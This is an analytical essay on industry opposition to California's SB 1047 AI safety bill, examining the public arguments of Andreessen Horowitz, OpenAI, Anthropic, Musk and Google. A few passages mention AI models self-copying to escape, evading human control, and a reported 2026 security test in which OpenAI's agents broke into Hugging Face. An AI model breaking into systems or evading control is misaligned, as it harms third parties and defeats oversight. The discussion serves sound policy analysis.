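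The 19 opponents on the committee's June list included the Flasher Barricade Association, the California Land Title Association and a coalition of small and disabled veteran businesses. Few of their members were likely to be planning a $100 million training run, and these groups were clearly not accelerationist. They probably signed because the Chamber of Commerce asked them to, or because they dislike any new liability. So an organisation could oppose the bill out of a general dislike of regulation, without owning AI shares or holding a theory about technology and human welfare.

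The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy told the committee that they would support the bill if it were amended, so privacy and civil liberties groups did not oppose it as a bloc.

### What the campaign achieved

Andreessen Horowitz's clearest effect was on the bill's text. Wiener insisted in July that the perjury clause threatened only liars, but in August he removed it and added the minimum cost for fine-tuning. Andreessen Horowitz had complained about the clause and the lack of a minimum, but so had others. In an overview of the August amendments, the bill's supporters attributed them to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers.

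The legislature passed the bill despite the firm's opposition, though more senators voted against it in August than in May. The decision then fell to Governor Newsom, who had doubts about the bill before the firm commented on it. KQED reported that when asked about the bill in May, he said lawmakers had to balance calls for regulation against overdoing it. He spent the summer promoting AI and signed an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia.

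Newsom's veto message repeated only some of the firm's arguments. He shared its worry about innovation and, like Midha, objected that the bill regulated models without regard to how people used them, but he didn't mention jail. His main complaint was that the bill didn't cover small models, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had spent the summer protesting that it would cover too many of them.

The polls that Transformer cites put support for the bill at 77 per cent of Californians. Few voters can have known much about it, so the figure may mostly reflect how the pollsters described the bill. Still, the polls don't suggest that Newsom was responding to public pressure when he vetoed it. He may have been listening to the industry, to Pelosi and other Democrats, or to the adviser Andreessen Horowitz had hired. Or he may have meant what he said in May. The record doesn't show that he would have signed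 the bill if the firm had stayed out of it.

### Casado's second thoughts

Martin Casado was among the loudest opponents of the bill. Ten weeks after the veto, he told a *Fortune* conference that he didn't want that role again. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, quotes him as saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias". He thought he should be one voice among many, but said that on SB 1047 "I was actually driving the conversation". He hoped academics and technologists would advise policymakers in future.

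Casado still opposed the bill. He called it the worst of the hundreds of AI proposals before American legislators because it made developers liable, which he said broke with 30 to 40 years of software policy. But he allowed that liability might, "maybe", be worth trying for AI, a softer position than Midha's in June. Lobbyists rarely volunteer that their stake might be distorting their judgement, and Casado deserves some credit for doing so. But admitting a bias doesn't show whether he would have opposed the bill without it.

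Eight months later, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a lobbying campaign to persuade New York's governor to veto that state's AI safety bill, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). By February 2026, senior White House officials regularly called Andreessen Horowitz's chief lobbyist in Washington, Collin McCune, before any other outsider about decisions affecting AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026).

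## What reasons did investors give in public?

From December 2023 to December 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and the venture capital industry's trade association published at least nine texts criticizing laws like SB 1047. They mostly argued that these laws would hurt startups, help large companies and weaken America against its rivals. They gave the future of humanity as a reason in only one of the nine, which Ben Horowitz published two months before Wiener introduced the bill.

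### Nine texts and seven arguments

That early text, *Politics and the Future* (Horowitz, 2023), announced that Andreessen Horowitz would start funding political candidates. Four more texts come from the summer of the campaign. Midha addressed founders and Californian voters, Andreessen Horowitz answered Senator Wiener, and NVCA wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee. In the fourth, *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz didn't mention SB 1047, but they listed AI regulators among the threats to startups and promised to judge politicians on that issue alone.

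The other four are policy statements by the firm's staff. Perault (2025) addressed *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* to state legislators and the new Congress. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarised the firm's advice to the White House. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) accused politicians of praising entrepreneurs while legislating against them. In December 2025 the firm made nine proposals to Congress in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*.

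In the table below, "main" means the writer spends more than one sentence on an argument or makes it in more than one place, and "brief" means a single sentence or a passing remark. Any claim that regulation helps large companies against small ones counts as regulatory capture, whether or not the writer uses the phrase. The last column includes only appeals to the long-run welfare of people everywhere, so a promise of new medicines or higher American living standards does not count.

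| Text and audience | Startups and jobs | Regulatory capture | China and national strength | Open source | Legal vagueness | Disbelief in catastrophic risk | Humanity's long-run future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz, December 2023 (public) | Brief | Brief | Main | No | No | No | Main |
| Midha, June 2024 (founders, voters) | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | No |
| Andreessen and Horowitz, July 2024 (public) | Main | Main | Main | No | No | No | No |
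| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2024 (Wiener) | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | No | No |
| NVCA, August 2024 (Assembly) | Main | No | Brief | No | Main | No | No |
| Perault, January 2025 (legislators) | Main | Main | No | No | No | No | No |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues, March 2025 (White House) | Main | Main | Main | Brief | No | Brief | No |
| McCune, September 2025 (public) | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | No |
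| a16z's roadmap, December 2025 (Congress) | Main | Main | Main | Brief | No | Brief | No |

Another reader might move a few cells by one grade. The last column depends most on the grading rule, because most of the writers promise that AI will improve people's lives in some way. NVCA mentions medicine and climate change, and McCune asks what "lives we could have saved" if regulation had not got in the way. McCune's question is a mild version of Andreessen's claim in the manifesto that slowing AI is a form of murder.

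### How much of the creed is missing

The table suggests that investors argued mostly from competition, law and national strength, and not from any larger worldview. The manifesto's economic argument is an exception. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz repeat what Andreessen had told the founders of e/acc, that slow growth turns politics into a fight over who gets what share.

The grander claims disappeared, such as the techno-capital machine and the idea that intelligence will solve every problem, and the argument is now about America. Andreessen and Horowitz hope for a "Second American Century". In their podcast episode *Politics & the Future of Tech* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), they discussed what it would take for America to remain America for the next hundred years. By June 2026, Horowitz was describing a new mission for a16z, to help "America and her allies" as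 well as founders.

The closest Midha comes to a worldview is his disbelief in the danger. He says AI models are "no different than databases" and fears about them are "largely science fiction". The comparison is poor because a database returns what somebody put into it, while a language model can write a program nobody has written before, and its makers find out what it can do by testing it. Midha is more careful when he says a model going rogue is "highly unlikely", though he doesn't say how unlikely.

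Only Midha and McCune develop this argument, and neither was writing to an official. In the firm's letter to Wiener, Ramaswamy called the senator's aim laudable and argued that making bioweapons was already a crime. NVCA told the Assembly that it shared the goal of safe AI. In the advice to the White House, McCune and his colleagues complained about rules based on "speculative fear". Six months later, on the firm's website, he mocked speculation about "killer robots". The firm seems to have adjusted at least this argument to its audience, though the evidence is only two examples.

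### Did the firm hide the creed, or was it not the reason?

The partners may have believed the manifesto but left most of it out of these texts because it wouldn't persuade a member of the Assembly, or the manifesto may have had little to do with their opposition. Ramaswamy, a lawyer, was answering a senator's legal claims point by point, so he would probably have left out the destiny of mankind whatever he thought about it.

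Interviews with friendly hosts are useful evidence because the speakers had less reason to hold back. If the partners opposed the bills because of accelerationist beliefs they were hiding, those beliefs should come up in these interviews. Otherwise, the partners should talk about startups there too.

When speaking to friendly audiences, investors mostly talked about startups. Midha's piece is an edited conversation from a16z's podcast. In spring 2026, McCune and Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, talked for about an hour in a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy* and kept returning to regulatory capture and the cost of compliance. The title of The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Perault, *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, also refers to a "techno-optimist" agenda, but according to its summary the interview was about protecting startups from capture.

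The founders gave similar reasons in *Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), where their three main arguments for their choice of presidential candidate were about taxes, AI and crypto, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen told The Free Press that the 2024 election was existential for AI, crypto and startups, which is a much smaller claim than calling it existential for humanity.

In the 2026 podcast, Perault says that he and his colleagues are "incredible optimists", and that a ban on AI for under-18s would therefore throw away enormous benefits to prevent smaller harms. This is accelerationist reasoning on a modest scale, and someone who expected less from AI would weigh the ban differently.

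These conversations were still public, and the firm's opponents could listen to them. The firm's emails from the weeks when it decided to fight SB 1047 would be better evidence. Letters to the investors in its funds would help less, since a fund manager will write about returns in any case. Two long interviews with Andreessen would also be worth coding by the rule used above: Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, recorded at the firm's own summit eight days before Wiener introduced the bill, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Andreessen*.

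Even if the texts contained none of the manifesto's themes, that wouldn't show that money was the motive, because a person can sincerely believe that regulation protects monopolies or that America must stay ahead of China. The texts are better evidence of which beliefs the firm relied on than of whether it held them for financial reasons.

### Do thresholds go out of date?

Ramaswamy's best illustration is the export controls of the 1990s, when the United States restricted sales of powerful computers to certain countries based on how many operations they could perform per second. A modern phone would have needed a licence under those limits. A fixed limit does go out of date, but the government dealt with this by raising it several times as computers improved.

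The version of SB 1047 that Ramaswamy was criticising offered a similar remedy, letting a new state regulator change the threshold starting in 2027. He also objected to this, because the bill put no limits on the regulator's discretion. Each complaint is fair by itself, but together they rule out both a fixed threshold and an adjustable one, unless legislators were willing to update the number themselves every year or two.

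The firm's objections to testing are just as hard to satisfy together. Ramaswamy told Wiener that auditors would struggle because nobody had agreed on standard measures of AI safety. In 2026, when some Democrats in Congress wanted a federal agency to supply such measures, Perault warned that large companies would gain control of them. He preferred that the government publish many benchmarks that startups could run cheaply, so that buyers could choose the models they thought safe. This would protect buyers but do little for bystanders, because someone planning an attack would willingly use the model with the worst safety score.

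By December 2025 the firm needed a threshold of its own, because its roadmap would make developers publish basic facts about their models but exempt "less powerful" ones. The firm didn't explain how to measure power, and it has not proposed a better measure than computation.

Some of the complaints about vagueness are also weaker than they look. Ramaswamy warned that the bill's definition of artificial intelligence might cover ordinary tools because it left words such as "outputs" and "influence" undefined. But the bill's duties applied only to models above its computation and cost thresholds, so even a loose definition would not have affected ordinary tools. His objection to "reasonable assurance" was stronger, and Wiener dropped the phrase less than two weeks after receiving the letter.

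### Should the law punish misuse instead?

Perault makes the fullest case for regulating the use of AI but not its development. He points out that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but no special code governs how hammers are made. Congress didn't regulate TCP/IP, the protocol that carries data across the internet, and people who committed crimes online were still liable. He concludes that prosecutors should enforce existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection, and that legislators should fill any gaps they find.

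This works well for the harms on his list. Fraud is common and its victims usually notice it eventually, so prosecutors can learn as they go. As Perault says in the podcast, an impact assessment that a company writes before anybody has been cheated probably prevents very little fraud.

The hammer is a weak analogy for a model that might help kill thousands of people. The law often regulates dangerous products before anyone uses them. Drug companies and aircraft makers, for example, need approval before they can sell. According to Ramaswamy's own letter, a company can be strictly liable for a design defect once it has sold or distributed the product, which would include a badly designed hammer. TCP/IP is an even weaker analogy, because it carries whatever people send but doesn't help them work out how to make a pathogen.

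Punishing misuse also requires a person to punish, and there might be no malicious user in some of the disasters SB 1047 covered, such as those caused by a model acting with little human oversight. Ramaswamy complained that the bill regulated developers who might never sell anything, but thieves can steal a model before its release, when only the developer can secure it.

Midha went further than Perault by proposing "zero liability at the model layer", which would have freed developers from lawsuits as well as regulation and left the law to act only on users. Developers are best able to test models and add safeguards, but they would have had no legal reason to do either. The firm later moved away from this position in its roadmap, which lets states continue to hear tort claims.

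In the roadmap, the firm also shifts its position on risk. It suggests that a federal office should test models for their usefulness in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and for "the ability to evade human control". Eighteen months earlier, Midha had called such concerns "entirely non-existent". The firm still doesn't accept that AI makes cyberattacks a bigger problem overall. It concedes that AI will let people with little skill attack critical infrastructure, but says that AI adds no new net risk because defenders have it too. That is true only if defenders improve as quickly as attackers, and a hospital or water company may not.

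In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Ramaswamy, Perault and Martin Casado say lawmakers should not regulate development until they better understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with older tools. That condition is sensible if somebody is measuring the risk, and the federal tests in the roadmap would be one way to do so. But the firm doesn't want the results to decide whether a company may release a model. Perault says he regards any required score as licensing. He and McCune object even to a voluntary certificate that would give a company some protection from lawsuits, because startups might find it harder to get. So under the firm's proposals, the government could find that a model was dangerous and have no power to stop its release.

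### Do safety rules protect large companies?

The argument about incumbents appears in eight of the nine texts. McCune's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 banking law that Peltzman also used as an example. McCune writes that more than a thousand small banks have closed since then while the largest banks have grown. But the number of American banks had been falling by hundreds a year since the 1980s, so the law can't be responsible for all the closures. He also wrongly claims that SB 1047 would have banned open source and that it passed almost unanimously.

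The general point is still a good one, because compliance costs much the same for a small company as for a large one. If a law cost every covered developer $5 million a year, a laboratory that spends $100 million a year on training would pay 5 per cent of that budget, and one that spends $1 billion would pay 0.5 per cent. The burden of SB 1047 would therefore have been heaviest for the smallest companies it covered. Perault, writing for a16z in February 2025, added that a patchwork of state laws would multiply these costs, which large platforms could bear but which might "cripple Little Tech".

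A threshold gives companies below it an advantage over larger ones, unless it later moves to cover them, as Andreessen Horowitz predicts. Dodd-Frank doesn't help test that prediction, because community banks had to comply with parts of the law from the start.

Ramaswamy also tells Wiener that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about the bill. This is in tension with his claim that it would benefit big technology companies. Both can be true, since a large company may dislike a law that costs it money even if the law hurts its rivals more.

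### Is "Little Tech" self-serving?

*The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) called Andreessen Horowitz's *The Little Tech Agenda* "a VC wish list" six days after it appeared. David Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, argued that the firm's positions simply follow its investments. It invests in crypto companies and AI startups, and it wants light rules for both industries. He argued that it also wants the government to buy from companies like those it funds, which a consistent libertarian would not want.

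He also looked at the firm's political spending. Horowitz had promised to support candidates who favoured an "optimistic technology-enabled future", and had named AI, crypto and biology as the technologies that mattered. By July 2024 the firm had given nearly $50 million to political committees, most of it to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democratic members of Congress. Someone who believed in all three technologies could have had a reason to focus on crypto, because federal agencies were suing crypto companies and had barely begun to regulate AI. But the firm also had a great deal to lose in crypto.

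The agenda's position on mergers supports Karpf better. Andreessen and Horowitz accuse large companies of trying to strangle startups, then complain a few paragraphs later that regulators won't let those same companies buy startups. Someone worried mainly about monopoly would want regulators to block many of these purchases, but a venture fund needs buyers for its shares. Allowing the sales could also benefit the public, because people invest more readily in a startup if they can sell it later, but the agenda doesn't make this argument. It also says that a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which would fall directly on investors, would "absolutely kill" startups and the venture industry.

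The label "Little Tech" is flexible too. In November 2024 Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, discussed a joint statement that their firm had just issued with the leaders of Microsoft, one of the world's largest incumbents. Two companies can agree about policy without either giving up its principles, but the firm evidently didn't regard every large company as an enemy of startups. Karpf expected the firm to have replaced "Little Tech" with yet another slogan by 2026, but McCune and Perault were still using the phrase that spring.

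Investors had answers to the charge of self-interest. In September, NVCA (2024) began its veto request to Newsom by explaining that venture funds invest the money of pension funds, endowments and foundations. Andreessen Horowitz says in its roadmap that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it loses money if AI products turn out to be unsafe. That gives it a reason to care about customers, who can stop buying, but much less reason to care about bystanders, because a fund can lose only what it invested, however much harm a company does.

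A self-serving argument can still be true, and the point about fixed costs would be just as good if a charity made it. Self-interest is more useful for explaining what the investors left out. None of the nine texts estimates what compliance would cost or how likely a disaster is, although estimating costs and probabilities is a large part of an investor's job.

The firm has made a few concessions that could burden startups of the kind it funds. Its roadmap accepts parental controls, a ban on use by children under 13 without a parent's consent, and a duty to tell minors that a chatbot isn't human. But these rules are mild, and legislators in both parties were already demanding protections for children, so the firm gave up little by accepting them.

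## Why did OpenAI oppose SB 1047 while warning of catastrophic risk?

Andreessen Horowitz could oppose SB 1047 without contradicting itself, because its partners mostly denied that AI might cause a catastrophe. OpenAI's position was harder to explain. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in 2023 that AI might end in disaster and asked Congress for a regulator stronger than anything in SB 1047, but the company came out against the bill in August 2024.

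### What Altman asked Congress for

Altman testified before a U.S. Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. He would also write safety tests that a model had to pass before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and require audits by independent experts.

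Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) described a familiar tactic in which executives avoid opposing regulation outright and promote the kind they prefer. But Altman could have supported a softer approach at the hearing. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, which is roughly what Andreessen Horowitz argued later. Altman instead asked for a new agency, a much stricter measure. Still, Congress was unlikely to create one soon, so he risked little by asking.

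Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it too. The centre's political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047.

The bill was milder than Altman's own proposals in most respects:

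| | Altman, May 2023 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A licence that the agency could withdraw | None needed |
| Tests before release | Set by the government, and the model must pass | Chosen by the developer, with no release if an unreasonable risk remained |
| Outside audits | Required | Required every year from 2026 |
| Regulator | A new federal agency, and later some international standard | A state agency and the Attorney General |

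Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) emphasized the first difference in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

SB 1047 went further than Altman had on liability. He told Senator Dick Durbin that companies like his bore "a lot of responsibility" for their tools, as did users and the firms building on those tools, but that he didn't yet know how the law should divide it. The bill made the original developer responsible for some of what other people did with its model.

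### The letter of 21 August 2024

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the company's letter opposing the bill (OpenAI, 2024). Six days earlier, Wiener had announced amendments that would remove the perjury clause and the proposed new regulator. Kwon's main objection was that a state was doing the regulating, and he didn't mention fines, lawsuits, audits or the shutdown requirement.

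He argued that protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is a matter of national security, and that federal agencies have the expertise for it. He wrote that states would spread the few specialists too thinly if they competed for them. This argument has some merit, because much of what testers need to know about such weapons is secret and held by the federal government. But SB 1047 left the design of the tests to developers, not state officials. States also already do some work of this kind. California, for example, has licensed users of radioactive material since 1962 under an agreement with the federal government.

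A preference for federal law isn't by itself a reason to oppose SB 1047, because Congress could have preempted the state law later with its own statute. OpenAI also needed to argue that the bill would do damage in the meantime or make a good federal law less likely. Kwon made the first argument when he wrote about innovation and talent.

The weakest part of the letter is its argument that the bill would drive companies and talent out of California. Kwon quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California", and wrote that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Incorporating elsewhere would not have freed a company from the bill, and withholding models from California would have meant losing its customers in the country's most populous state. The bill put few duties on individual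 engineers, and its whistleblower rules would have protected them. Kwon did not estimate how many might leave or explain why they would.

He also compared AI with the telephone and the internet, saying the federal government is the main regulator of both. The telephone is a weak example, because state commissions set local rates for most of the twentieth century.

As evidence that Washington was already acting, Kwon listed three federal bills that OpenAI had endorsed. One would have given congressional backing to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a new federal testing body. The other two concerned AI education and computing resources for researchers. None would have required a laboratory to do anything about a dangerous model. Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on" to President Biden's executive order on AI, but it had actually joined a set of voluntary commitments from July 2023, as he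 correctly explained earlier in the same letter. President Trump revoked the order five months after the letter, which left the federal system weaker than Kwon had described.

### Replies from Wiener and two former employees

Wiener answered that the letter did not "criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This is nearly right, since Kwon named two provisions, the safety protocols and the Board of Frontier Models, but objected only to California being in charge of them. Wiener also took the letter as an admission that the bill was workable, but Kwon wrote only that OpenAI supported "the intent behind some of its provisions".

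A day after OpenAI's letter, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) replied in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They told Governor Newsom and the legislature's leaders that they had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. They called its complaints about the bill "not constructive" and doubted that the company was making them in good faith.

They also wrote that OpenAI had made departing staff sign away the right to criticise it or lose millions of dollars in vested equity, and that it had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures. These episodes don't refute what Kwon wrote about federal power, but they suggest an interest he left out, since SB 1047 protected whistleblowers and OpenAI had recently tried to keep its former employees quiet.

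They also answered the arguments against the bill. They wrote that OpenAI had threatened to leave Europe over the EU's AI Act but had stayed. They expected no meaningful law from Congress, and said that if one came, it could override California's. They also said most of the bill's requirements matched promises that OpenAI and others had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul, so the bill's main effect would be to let the public see whether the companies kept those promises.

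This last point also weakens their argument, however, because if the requirements would have cost OpenAI almost nothing, money is a poor explanation of its opposition. The burden must have been enforcement itself, since a company can reinterpret a voluntary promise more easily than a statute when a rival is about to release a better model. Saunders and Kokotajlo drew the harsher conclusion that OpenAI's opposition raised doubts about how firmly it held to its commitments.

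### Anthropic's answer to the same bill

On the day Kwon signed his letter, Amodei sent Newsom one about the same bill and came to a different conclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic were very similar companies. Both were based in San Francisco, trained frontier models, sold access to them without releasing the weights, and had written policies for managing catastrophic risk. Amodei had worked at OpenAI until he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic.

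Anthropic hadn't supported the bill at first. In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if legislators made a long list of changes. It wanted the state to require every large developer to publish a safety plan, without dictating the plan's contents. If a poor plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability even if somebody else had set it off.

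Anthropic defended that liability by contrasting AI developers with laptop makers. It argued that a court wouldn't blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of its product, because the maker can't realistically prevent the misuse. But developers can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that they have a duty to look into how people might misuse a model and to take reasonable steps against it. Midha, of Andreessen Horowitz, had used the example of a carmaker and a modified car to reach the opposite conclusion. Anthropic's premise is stronger than Midha's for models that stay on the company's own servers. It is weaker for open-weight models, because others can train the refusals away.

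The legislature accepted some of the requests:

| What Anthropic asked for in July | Final text |
|---|---|
| Penalties only after a catastrophe, with exceptions for dishonesty, a missing plan or an imminent risk | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions at any time |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, though an existing agency took on some of its work |
| Drop the uniform price schedule | Dropped |
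| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Treat fine-tuning as a new model only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater | $10 million |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Kept |
| Limit whistleblower protection to safety plans and to direct employees | Kept broad |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | 72 hours |

Amodei judged the amended bill to be "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". In his August letter, he concluded that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said he was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He still worried about injunctions before any harm had occurred, and about how state rules for auditors would work in practice. He thought the bill's supporters had caused some of the opposition by underrating the burden of unnecessary rules until late in the process. But he expected serious misuse of AI to become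 possible within as little as one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in that time.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore agreed that the risk was serious and that the federal government might be best placed to handle national security. They disagreed about whether it would act. Waiting for a federal law is reasonable if one is expected within a year. Otherwise, the choice is between a state law and no law. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law, so Amodei's forecast was the better one.

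The disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic acted purely on principle. Several of its requests would have reduced its own legal exposure. It also wanted narrower whistleblower protection, which is odd for a safety advocate, though it said it feared leaks of its intellectual property. Saunders and Kokotajlo praised Anthropic's approach while disagreeing with some of the changes. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to side with the bill. It presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful laboratory, so outright opposition would have damaged its image more than it damaged OpenAI's.

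### Musk and Google

Elon Musk announced his support for SB 1047 on 26 August. In a post quoted by Fortune (2024), he called it "a tough call" that would upset some people, but said California should "probably pass" the bill because of the risk to the public. The law would almost certainly have applied to his company xAI, which was training very large models. He said he had wanted AI regulation for more than 20 years, and he told American governors in 2017, six years before he founded xAI, that they should regulate AI.

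Rivalry may have made it easier for Musk to support the bill. He had co-founded OpenAI and was suing it that August, and any delay to the leading laboratories would have helped his newer one, xAI, catch up. But the bill did not exempt latecomers, and xAI probably had more work to do to comply than OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because it had not published a safety policy like theirs.

Andreessen Horowitz also owned part of xAI, though far less than Musk did. Any loss the bill caused xAI would have fallen on both in proportion to their stakes, yet Musk backed the bill and the firm campaigned against it. The firm's stake in xAI doesn't explain why they disagreed, though its many other holdings might.

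Google's position looks more like OpenAI's. Hassabis had signed the extinction statement, and Google DeepMind had a written framework for dangerous capabilities, yet Google objected to the bill. Some accounts list Google as an outright opponent, but a Reuters report carried by ThePrint said only that Google and Meta had "expressed concerns in letters to Wiener".

| Laboratory | Warning by its leader | Published safety policy by August 2024 | Position on the final bill |
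|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed the extinction statement | Yes | Opposed |
| Google | Hassabis signed the statement | Yes | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Signed the statement | Yes | Cautiously favourable |
| xAI | Long-standing calls for regulation | No | In favour |

Four cases are too few to prove much, but the table rules out the simplest explanations. Belief in catastrophic risk didn't decide a laboratory's position, since OpenAI and Google objected to the bill even though they had leaders who professed that belief. Nor did the burden of writing a safety policy, since xAI had no policy and supported the bill. Size fits a little better, because the two objectors were the larger businesses and had more sales to lose from a delayed release.

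### Market position, reputation and rivals

OpenAI was the market leader in 2024, and the leader has the most to lose when a law slows every company down. Saunders and Kokotajlo mention that it was raising billions of dollars to build more capable models. Altman told Senator Kennedy in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid only enough for health insurance. That weakens the case that he wanted to enrich himself, but it is little evidence about the company's motives, since its staff held valuable shares and its investors expected a return.

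Concern for reputation explains OpenAI's warnings better than it explains its letter opposing the bill. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound impressive, and signing a statement commits a company to nothing. Opposing the bill, however, drew accusations of hypocrisy. If OpenAI had cared mainly about looking responsible, it could have responded to the bill as Anthropic did.

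Another theory is that OpenAI wanted rules to burden its competitors. Andreessen had this in mind when he wrote about Baptists and bootleggers, and licensing does favour companies that can afford a licence. But GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed, would also have been a good opportunity to hurt rivals in 2024. The bill would have made open releases of the most powerful models legally riskier, and this would have troubled Meta far more than OpenAI, which kept its weights private.

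One commercial motive, the desire for legal predictability, fits both OpenAI's request for licences and its opposition to SB 1047. A licence settles in advance whether a developer has met the legal standard, and the developer can cite the government tests it passed if something goes wrong. SB 1047 offered no such approval, so a developer would have decided for itself what reasonable care meant, and a court might have disagreed after a disaster. According to ThePrint, OpenAI complained that the bill created "an uncertain legal environment". A company that wanted predictability above all could have asked for the strict rule in 2023 and opposed the vaguer one a year later without changing its mind. Altman's next actions count against this explanation.

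### After the veto

On 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate, now under Republican control, for a hearing on how America could win the AI race. When senators asked how licensing would help, he said that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025). Such a rule would be federal, so Kwon's objection to SB 1047 didn't apply to it. Altman himself had proposed something similar in 2023.

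Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reported that executives at the hearing asked for a hands-off approach and noted that Altman's stance had shifted. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with "the vibes". This seems the most likely explanation of the change. Models had become more capable in those two years, which should have made someone who feared them in 2023 more worried. Altman might have learned that licensing was impractical, as many people who take AI risk seriously believe, but then he should have offered the senators another way to keep dangerous models off the market.

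By then OpenAI had also asked for federal preemption, advising the White House in March 2025 to relieve AI developers of state rules and offering voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. Kwon had objected in his letter to "a patchwork of state laws", arguing that federal policy would do the job better. The new proposal would have removed the state laws without replacing them with binding federal duties.

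OpenAI was less hostile to Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. A State Senate press release from his office described the bill as putting into law the voluntary safety commitments that OpenAI and other companies had already made. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed a testing agreement with a federal agency or joined Europe's code of practice. In doing so, OpenAI conceded that a state may have such rules, which Kwon had denied a year earlier, but tried to ensure that they added little to what it was doing elsewhere.

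The company changed course again in 2026. It supported SB 813 and AB 1405, California's two laws on AI auditors, and on 9 September, the day Newsom signed them, it called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI gave up little by supporting the state laws, since neither requires the audits that Altman had recommended in 2023. The call for mandatory rules was a larger concession, because in 2025 the company had offered only voluntary cooperation.

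An incident in July 2026 may have prompted OpenAI's September announcement. During a security test, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That gave OpenAI good reason to take the danger more seriously, and also to expect legislation and want a hand in writing it. Either motive would have led to the same announcement, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. A better test will be whether OpenAI supports a federal bill with audits and penalties, particularly one that leaves stronger state laws in place.

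OpenAI has been much more consistent about who should regulate AI than about how strictly. At the 2023 hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus warned that companies might have to train separate models if Missouri and California had different rules. Altman agreed, though his own remarks were about international standards. Kwon argued for federal rather than state regulation in 2024, and OpenAI repeated the argument in 2025 and 2026. Altman's agreement with Marcus came nine months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so the preference for national rules is probably sincere, though any company selling one product in fifty states would want the same. How much regulation OpenAI asked for has varied with what Washington was willing to consider. It asked for a licensing agency when a Democratic Senate was alarmed about AI, and for almost nothing when a Republican Senate wanted to beat China.

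## Did Meta oppose the bills to protect its open-weights strategy?

OpenAI argued mainly about which government should regulate AI, while Meta's complaint was more specific. In 2024, Meta let anyone download the weights of its best models, the Llama family, and it said SB 1047 would make that too risky. If this was the real reason for Meta's opposition, it should have eased once the company stopped publishing its best model. Meta stopped in April 2026, but by then it was planning to spend $65 million on state politics.

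### What a developer can't take back

A company such as OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, so when someone uses one to plan an attack, the company may spot it in the logs, close the account, add a filter or withdraw the model. A developer that has published its weights can't monitor, fix or switch off the copies running on other people's machines. It also can't rely on the model's refusals, because others can train them away.

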